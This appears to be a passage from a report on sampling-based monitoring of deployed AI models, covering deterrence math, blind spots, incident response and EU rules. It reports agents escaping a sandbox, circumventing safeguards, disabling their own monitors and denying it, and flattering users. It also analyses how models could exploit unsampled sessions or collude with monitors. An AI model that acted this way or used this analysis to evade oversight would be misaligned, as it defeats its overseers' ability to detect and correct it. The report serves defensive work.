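The calculations so far assume that misbehavior occurs at the same rate whether or not a monitor is reading. This is true of ordinary errors. A model that sometimes invents citations will keep doing so at the same rate after the developer starts sampling its conversations. But some users try many versions of a harmful request until one gets through, and a capable model might behave differently when it expects a check. The table shows how far the earlier results hold in these cases.

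| Result | Ordinary errors | Users who probe | Models that react to monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected catches, n × p × q × r | Holds | Holds if r is the recall on the adapted requests | Holds if the model can't tell which sessions the monitor reads |
| Upper bound from a clean sample | Holds | Same condition | Same condition, and only for the current level of monitoring |
| Average wait, 1 ÷ (q × r) cases | Holds | Grows as users find what the monitor misses | Has no limit if the model misbehaves only in unread sessions |
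| Forecast for next month | Holds while the model and its use stay the same | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The developer controls the sampling rate q in every column, as long as nobody can predict which records the monitor will read. Recall can drop much more easily. If users settle on wordings that the monitor recognizes only 10% of the time, the bound from a clean month in the running example rises from 1.25 in a million to 10 in a million, and the average number of cases needed for one catch rises from 125 to 1,000.

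### What a user learns by probing

When a check blocks requests, users learn immediately which ones it detects. They learn much less from offline monitoring, especially if it covers only a sample.

Suppose the monitor always recognizes 80% of the possible wordings of a harmful request and never recognizes the other 20%, and the developer closes an account as soon as it catches someone. If the monitor reads everything, a user whose account stays open after making the request knows that the monitor misses that wording. If it reads 1% of conversations, it probably never read the request, so the chance that it misses the wording rises only from 20% to 20.2%. Even after using the same wording 300 times without being caught, the user could be only 84% sure.

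This doesn't protect the developer much, since the 300 requests succeeded. But it is a good reason to run an offline monitor behind a blocking check, because users who learn to get past the blocking check still face a second check that gives them almost no feedback.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee follows the rules, and the inspectee may gain by breaking them. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious studies to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on how to verify treaties.

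In the basic game, someone who breaks the rules gains G if the inspector misses it and loses L if the inspector catches it. Someone who follows the rules gains and loses nothing. A sampled monitor catches each attempt with probability q × r, so the average result of an attempt is

(1 − q × r) × G − q × r × L

Breaking the rules doesn't pay, on average, when

q × r ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

Suppose a harmful request is worth $1 to a user who, if caught, would lose an account that costs $200 to replace. The threshold for deterrence is 1 ÷ 201, or 0.5%. The monitor in the running example catches 0.8% of attempts, which is enough to deter this user. If a new account costs only $20, the threshold rises to 4.8%, and the monitor would have to read about 6% of conversations. If the request is worth $100 and the account costs $20, the threshold is 83%. With 80% recall, the monitor couldn't deter this user even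 if it read every conversation.

Many users will try more than once. The chance of catching at least one of k attempts is

1 − (1 − q × r)^k

| Sampling rate | Chance of catching one attempt | Chance of catching at least one of 100 | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Almost 100% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 8% | 99.98% | 11.5 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 55% | 124 |
| 0.02% | 0.016% | 1.6% | 6,249 |

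At a 1% sampling rate, a persistent user makes an average of 124 undetected attempts before first being caught, so the loss from being caught has to be at least 124 times the gain from each undetected attempt to deter them. A user who stops after ten attempts has an 8% chance of being caught.

The formula for k attempts assumes the monitor has an independent chance of recognizing each one. If it always recognizes some wordings and never recognizes others, as in the probing example, the chance of catching someone who repeats one wording 100 times falls from 55% to 51%, and it can't exceed 80% however many times they repeat it. Users can also spread their attempts over many accounts, so they lose little each time one is caught. A developer can often deter such users better by making accounts harder to replace than by reading more of their conversations.

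Avenhaus applies the theory to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In this model, paying and dodging the fare cost a passenger the same on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that chance is 5%. Some passengers still dodge the fare, because if everyone paid, the operator could save money by ending the checks, and passengers would then stop paying. At equilibrium, the share of dodgers equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1.50, that share is 2.5%.

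The model also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although the city was checking at close to the recommended rate. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could start checking.

### Evidence from Danish tax returns

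*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a test of deterrence on a representative sample of over 40,000 people in Denmark who filed income tax returns. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters that threatened an audit. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half of the recipients would be audited.

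The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had reported to the government, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Earlier audits and threatening letters changed how much income people reported themselves, but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

The threat of a check therefore changes people's behavior, but there is much less misreporting to deter when an independent record exists. An agent's tool calls, if a separate server logs them, are like wages reported by an employer. Its written reasoning and its summary of what it did are more like self-reported income, so a monitor should compare them with the logs wherever it can.

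The letters put the chance of an audit at 50% or 100%, so the experiment is weak evidence that a 0.8% chance would deter anyone. Taxpayers also can't abandon their identity as easily as a user can abandon an account.

### Whether detection can deter a model

A model has no money to lose, and it is unclear what else it would lose if a monitor caught it. If its only aim is to finish the current task, even certain detection by offline review wouldn't deter it, because the review happens after the task is finished. The threshold G ÷ (G + L) doesn't apply in this case, because it assumes that being caught takes away the gain.

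A model with no motives beyond its assigned task has no reason to hide from an offline monitor, so a random sample still gives a fair picture of its behavior. But it has a reason to get around a blocking check, because the check can stop it from finishing the task. By March 2026, OpenAI had seen no evidence that its internal coding agents had motives beyond their assigned tasks, though many had worked around restrictions to complete those tasks.

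Monitoring might deter a model with longer-term aims, because the developer could retrain or withdraw it if it were caught misbehaving. But a clean sample would show only that the model behaves well under the current level of monitoring, and it might start to misbehave if the developer cut the sampling rate. Deterrence would also fail if the model expected a very large gain from a single act. If the gain were ten times the loss, the threshold for deterrence would be 91%.

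METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how its tester disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. It concludes that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the tester almost immediately if they had also read the tester's notes. That conclusion depends on models writing down their plans where a monitor can read them. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. METR's conclusion may therefore not apply to newer models.

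OpenAI also disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work and that one had denied doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI is developing tests for that tendency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

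An agent should not be able to change the settings or code of its own monitor. The developer needs this protection whatever the motive for a change, although the motive matters for deterrence.

### Keeping the sample unpredictable

If nobody outside the monitoring system can tell which records a random sample will include, the sample is most useful against users or models that adapt. The developer can draw a secret random number for each session after it ends, so that nothing in the session shows whether the monitor will read it.

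Simpler rules can fail badly when people adapt to them. KFENCE can sample on a timer because memory bugs don't react to the timer, but a person who worked out the schedule could act just after each check. Similarly, in Avenhaus's model of a nuclear site, an operator who can see when an interim inspection happens may consider starting an illegal activity right after it.

Choosing a fixed 1% of accounts is also risky. If the monitor always reads the same accounts, it never checks the other 99%, and a user who makes one harmful request without being caught will probably never be caught. Sampling each conversation separately would give the monitor a 91% chance of catching at least one of a user's 300 attempts, compared with at most 1% for a fixed sample of accounts. A developer that needs to read whole accounts should choose new ones regularly.

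The selection must not depend only on content, because users can change what they write. The lightweight check described earlier picked out 60% of bad conversations for the monitor, which also read a random 0.5% of the rest. The check and the random sample together would lead to about 48% of cases being caught. If users learned to avoid everything that sets off the check, only the random sample would be left, and the catch rate would fall to 0.4%. The average number of cases up to the first catch would rise from about two to 250.

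Monitored and unmonitored sessions also have to look the same to users and models. A slower reply, an extra instruction in the prompt or a logging program that runs only in sampled sessions could reveal the monitoring. This matters even more for an agent that can inspect the computer it runs on. The simplest solution is to record every session in the same way and select the sample on a separate system.

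Gaps in coverage also become more dangerous. If 0.1% of traffic is unmonitored, it might contain about 0.1% of ordinary errors, but once users find the gap, it could contain nearly all of the deliberate misuse.

### Blind spots

A higher sampling rate can't make up for problems the monitor fails to recognize. If q is the chance that an interaction is sampled and r is the chance that the monitor catches a problem in a sampled interaction, the overall chance of a catch is q × r, which can never exceed r.

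A blind spot can make the monitoring appear to be working. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests a day in a form the monitor recognizes 80% of the time. Monitoring a 1% sample would catch about eight of them a day. If the users then switch to a form the monitor never recognizes, the catches stop. The developer might conclude that the users have given up, although they are making as many harmful requests as before.

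The Next Web reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, found a two-month campaign by AI agents on a public website, although the company had accepted a 20% increase in computing for new safety monitoring. By the outlet's count in September 2026, manual audits and outside researchers had found all the known agent breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic, and automated detection had found none. The developer needs a better monitor if the existing one read such sessions and missed the problem, or wider coverage if it never read them. A higher sampling rate would help only if the monitor had access to the behavior and could recognize it.

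To look for a monitor's blind spots, a developer needs evidence from other sources, such as users' complaints, reports from outsiders, and cases planted by testers who try to get past it. The developer can also keep a random sample of records and recheck them when a better monitor is available, so someone who gets past the current monitor could still be caught later.

### Whether to publish sampling rates

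GovAI recommends that companies publish their monitoring rates. The obvious objection is that users would learn where monitoring is weakest, and so might future models, which train on published text. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, the monitor read 16% of conversations with tools and 0.21% of the others. Someone who could do the same harm without tools could avoid them and reduce the chance of detection by a factor of 76.

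Inspection theory provides an argument for publishing the monitoring strategy. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In the Munich example, 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare partly because the operator would stop checking if everyone paid. If the operator could credibly promise to check 5% of passengers no matter what, passengers would gain nothing by dodging, and in the model everyone would pay. The operator would earn the same on average, since the extra fares would make up for the lost fines.

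An AI developer faces a similar temptation to save money by cutting back its monitoring after a year without a serious finding. A public commitment that outsiders can verify would make such cuts harder.

But announcing a rate deters people only if the rate is high enough. A letter telling Danish taxpayers they had a 0.8% chance of an audit might have reassured them. If users or models assume that a monitor reads everything, publishing a low rate would remove a useful misconception. Secrecy, however, would hide a low rate from customers and regulators, who might otherwise press the developer to raise it. If every type of traffic is already sampled at a high enough rate to deter misuse, publishing the rates reveals nothing that users or models could exploit.

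The best compromise is probably to publish a minimum rate for each type of traffic and the results of tests with planted cases, while keeping the triggers, the monitor's instructions and the random draws secret. An outside reviewer can check the secret material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal agents. METR states that it left out no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on this, rather than rely only on the companies'.

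### Monitors from the same model family

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor their agents with their own models. If a model schemed against its developer, a monitor built on the same model might deliberately not report it. Even without collusion, two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. For example, Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's repeated description of a real network as a simulation, though a model from another company might have accepted it too.

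The main argument for using a developer's own best model as the monitor is that a weaker one may not understand what a stronger agent is doing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to complete a hidden side task alongside an ordinary one while another model reviewed their actions. The relative strength of the two models affected how accurately the monitor detected the side tasks. Defenders can also point out that the misbehavior seen so far mostly comes from agents that push too hard to finish their tasks. A monitor doesn't share the agent's task, so it has little reason to cover for the agent.

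This defense is reasonable for current misbehavior, but it assumes that no model is scheming, which is one of the things the monitor is supposed to check. A developer can reduce the risk by adding a second monitor. OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, over each internal trajectory.

A less accurate second monitor may be more useful than a more accurate one if it catches more of the cases that the main monitor misses. Suppose that the main monitor misses 20% of cases. A second monitor from the same model family has 80% recall overall but catches only 10% of the cases that the main one misses, so together they catch 82%. A monitor from another family has only 70% recall overall but catches half of the missed cases, which brings the total to 90%. An older model from the same company may share more of the main monitor's weaknesses than an open-weight model from elsewhere. The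 developer can also run the open-weight model on its own computers, which avoids sending confidential records to a competitor.

A second monitor also requires more computing and adds false alarms, so the developer may want to run it on only part of the sample. To find out whether it is worth using, the developer can give both monitors the same planted cases and count how many only the second one catches. This test can reveal shared mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence against collusion, because a monitor that recognized the planted cases as a test could report them all.

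## Acting on a finding and feeding it into the next release

When reviewers confirm a case, the developer still has to limit the harm, repair the cause and keep the failure out of the next release. That takes six steps:

1. Judge how severe the failure is, including the cases that the monitor probably missed.
2. Search stored traffic for the same pattern.
3. Limit or pause the use that produces it.
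4. Look for the cause.
5. Repair the model or the system around it.
6. Add the case to the release tests, and check in live traffic that the repair works.

The order depends on the harm. If an agent is deleting customers' files, the developer should restrict deletions immediately and search afterwards.

In the running example, one catch in a month's sample suggests about 125 cases in that month's traffic, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 700. The developer should judge severity by the harm that 125 cases would do, rather than one.

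A confirmed case makes others easier to find because the developer knows what to look for. At the earlier estimate of 1 cent per check, having Claude Opus 5.5 read all 300 million conversations from the past 30 days would cost $3 million. If a simple search first picked out the 1% most similar to the confirmed case, the cost would fall to $30,000. Suppose this search keeps 90% of the real cases, and Opus recognizes 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations it reads. The developer would find about 216 of the month's 300 cases, along with 3,000 false alarms. The developer could use these cases to learn when the failure began, which products it affects and whom to warn. A developer that had stored only the random 1% would have about three cases to find.

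The developer can limit use of the model without knowing the cause of the problem, by blocking one kind of action, switching off a feature, returning to the previous version or pausing the model.

The developer can look for the cause by replaying the conversation many times, changing the instructions, the tools or the model version one at a time. If the failure returns in 300 of 1,000 replays, something in the conversation triggers it. If it returns in none of them, the reply was probably rare, but the developer can conclude only that its probability is below about 0.3%.

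### Repairing a model

When developers correct the faulty code identified in a GWP-ASan report, they remove the bug everywhere that code runs. A model's misbehavior has no equivalent piece of code to correct, and each available fix has its own weakness.

| Repair | Advantage | Why the failure may return |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction to the model | Quick to change | The model may not follow it in every conversation |
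| New filter | Stops the known form of the failure | Another form may get past it |
| Fewer permissions | Works whatever the model tries to do | The same tendency may do harm through another tool |
| Return to the previous version | Removes everything the update introduced | A later update may bring the failure back |
| Retraining | Can change the tendency itself | The change may not extend to unfamiliar situations |

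Retraining can also make a model worse in other ways, as it did with the monitor that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code.

The new release test should therefore include versions of the original case with different wording, languages, tools and lengths. The developer should keep some of these out of training, or the model might pass only because it has learned the test cases. Deployment simulation can add recent conversations similar to the one that went wrong.

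The developer makes the final check on live traffic. As calculated earlier, being 95% confident that the rate has fallen below one in a million takes about 37 days without detecting the failure at a 1% sampling rate, or nine hours if the monitor temporarily reads all traffic for this failure.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a response that included most of these steps. OpenAI had built an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, and a limited number of employees used it under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing release tests had not captured that behavior.

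In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found an improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's own instructions, which ask for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The consequences were mild, but if the model had leaked a secret, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

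In another case, the model tried to get hold of other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. After a safeguard blocked its first attempt, the model deliberately worked around the block. Its comments to the user and its reasoning both openly described what it was doing. OpenAI uses the case to argue that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

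OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new adversarial tests, since a useful test should resemble real tasks in content and length.
- It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session. The user then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.
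- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, but failed. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on the machine it was using. That command did no damage only because it timed out, so the "low severity" label is debatable.

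Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

The replay is useful but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing these situations, and the model doesn't always repeat the same action, partly because the company can't perfectly reconstruct the original environment. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed. If there were 20, each with one serious action, and the safeguards caught all 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of such actions. How much the clean record since then shows depends on the new monitor's recall, and OpenAI's October disclosure about agents that weakened their own monitoring suggests the broader problem persisted.

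OpenAI reports that improving a model on tests built from real incidents led to safer behavior in use, though it gives no figures. This is the result a developer most needs from step 6.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's release process.

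Tests on fixed sets of prompts, including those that measured behavior, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI based its decision on the favorable numbers instead.

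OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that a whole section of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, explains that they shouldn't be sycophantic.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread complaints from users, some of whom had seen the model support delusions and destructive ideas.

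OpenAI acted before it had established the cause. Its early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but in combination made the model flatter users more. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

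The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. This made the test least reliable at detecting the failure that the training had produced. A larger test with the same measure would probably have given the same wrong result. A monitor instructed to compare flattery in the old and new models might have found the problem during the A/B test, since the change was noticeable in ordinary use.

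Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgment.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to a small share of users and expands access only if nothing serious turns up. The GPT-4o rollout took about two days, which left little time to learn from the first users.

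Suppose the developer in the running example can carry out 100,000 monitor reviews a day. The table shows what those reviews achieve at each stage for a misbehavior that occurs once in a million conversations.

| Share of traffic | Conversations a day | Share that the monitor reads | Average wait for the first catch | Average cases up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100% | 125 days | 1.25 |
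| 1% | 100,000 | 100% | 12.5 days | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1 million | 10% | 12.5 days | 12.5 |
| 100% | 10 million | 1% | 12.5 days | 125 |

The monitor reads the same number of conversations a day once the release handles at least 1% of traffic, so detection takes just as long at 1% as at full release. But at 1%, the misbehavior happens about once before the monitor catches it, compared with 125 times at full release. A staged release therefore reduces the harm done before detection without any extra monitoring.

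The 0.1% stage is too small to find a misbehavior this rare, but it quickly reveals common ones. If the new model did calculator hacking as often as GPT-5.4 did, the monitor would have a 94% chance of catching at least one case on the first day. The developer could also use its 90,000 spare daily reviews on the old model's traffic to see whether the new model is worse.

Suppose the developer spends one week at 0.1%, two weeks at 1% and two weeks at 10%. About 15 cases would occur in those five weeks, and the chance of catching at least one before full release is about 90%. With an immediate full release, the chance of catching at least one in the same time would be 94%, but 350 cases would occur.

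Staying at 1% for all five weeks would also give a 94% chance, with only three or four cases. The 10% stage is still worthwhile because some failures affect very few users. If only 50 users ever trigger a failure, a random 1% of users has a 61% chance of including none of them, while a random 10% has a 0.5% chance.

The developer should choose these users at random, since employees and volunteers may use the model differently from everyone else. Even a random group won't reveal misuse by people who learn to exploit the model later. The developer should also decide in advance which findings will stop the expansion, because good overall ratings can make it tempting to continue, as they did with GPT-4o.

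### Which method suits which failure

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the developer can anticipate the failure, how often it happens and whether anyone can undo the harm.

| Kind of failure | Example | Main method | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and common | Inventing a tool's results | Release tests on replayed conversations | Sampled monitoring |
| Severe, with a trigger that testers can create | Helping with a biological weapon | Release tests by red-teamers | Blocking check |
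| Common but unforeseen | GPT-4o's flattery | Staged release | Sampled monitoring and complaints |
| Rare, recurring and tolerable | Inventing a citation once in a million conversations | Sampled monitoring | Release tests built from the cases found |
| New after release | Software that sends requests to the wrong servers | Sampled monitoring, with separate totals for each system | Complaints |
| Irreversible after one action | Permanently deleting a customer's files | Blocking check | Fewer permissions |
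| Spread over many steps that look harmless | An agent that works around a restriction | Blocking check that follows the whole trajectory | Offline review of every trajectory |

A failure can move to another row once the developer has found it. OpenAI did not foresee the flattery in April 2025, but once it had a test for flattery, it could catch the problem before the next release.

### How good the evidence for live monitoring is

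*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that practitioners face when they monitor AI systems in use. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and participants from more than ten federal agencies.

Rao and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods as "nascent". Participants and papers both noted a lack of trusted standards, and participants often found it unclear what to monitor and how. One participant said it was also unclear what the plan is after somebody detects an anomaly. Rao and colleagues want findings from live use to improve both system design and the tests before release. Their report records experts' views and does not test any monitoring method, so it is better evidence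 of what practitioners lack than of what works.

A larger review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, examined 94 sources for evidence that monitoring is effective. Of these, 37 were academic and 57 came from elsewhere, such as vendors' websites. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled settings, and only nine reported evaluations in live use. The evidence is especially limited for generative AI, which produces text or images. Of the 50 sources that covered it, 33 were websites for monitoring tools.

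The review also found that monitoring tools are much better at detecting problems than at explaining or resolving them. Detection and alerts are mostly automatic, while people still do much of the investigation. The most frequently reported difficulty was finding which part of a system had caused a problem (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). No source described monitoring every part of a system, from the incoming data to the effects on users. A developer may therefore see that the model's replies have become worse but be unable to tell whether the model, its data or the servers are responsible.

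Naveed and colleagues list how much traffic to sample among the field's open problems. They also recommend deliberately introducing faults and measuring whether the monitoring leads engineers to the source, so that planted cases would test diagnosis as well as detection. The lack of published evaluations doesn't mean that the tools fail, but developers should test a tool on their own traffic before relying on the vendor's claims.

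### What the EU AI Act requires after release

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. General-purpose models include the large language models behind chatbots.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The table gives the current dates.

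| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the European Commission |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| December 2, 2027 | Main rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | Main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

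Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect, document and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, but the article sets no sampling rate or minimum recall. According to the law firm Steptoe, the 2026 amendment replaced a planned mandatory template for the monitoring plan with guidance, but providers must still have a plan.

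The start date of this duty is slightly unclear. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the duties to monitor and report incidents as applying since August 2, 2026, to high-risk AI in some regulated products. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk start later, so the duties probably have little effect until then. Most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

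The EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. Many details are in a code of practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as one voluntary way to comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a report should include any related patterns found in monitoring after release, such as near misses. A sampled monitor could supply these if the provider keeps the records. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

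The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the 2026 amendment, says final guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk systems was still missing.

The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The office can order a provider to give it access to such a system and to keep data it needs for an investigation. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision must report serious incidents to it.

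Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that, as of October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the Act, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Until more are published, developers will largely have to decide for themselves how much traffic to monitor and how reliable the monitor must be.
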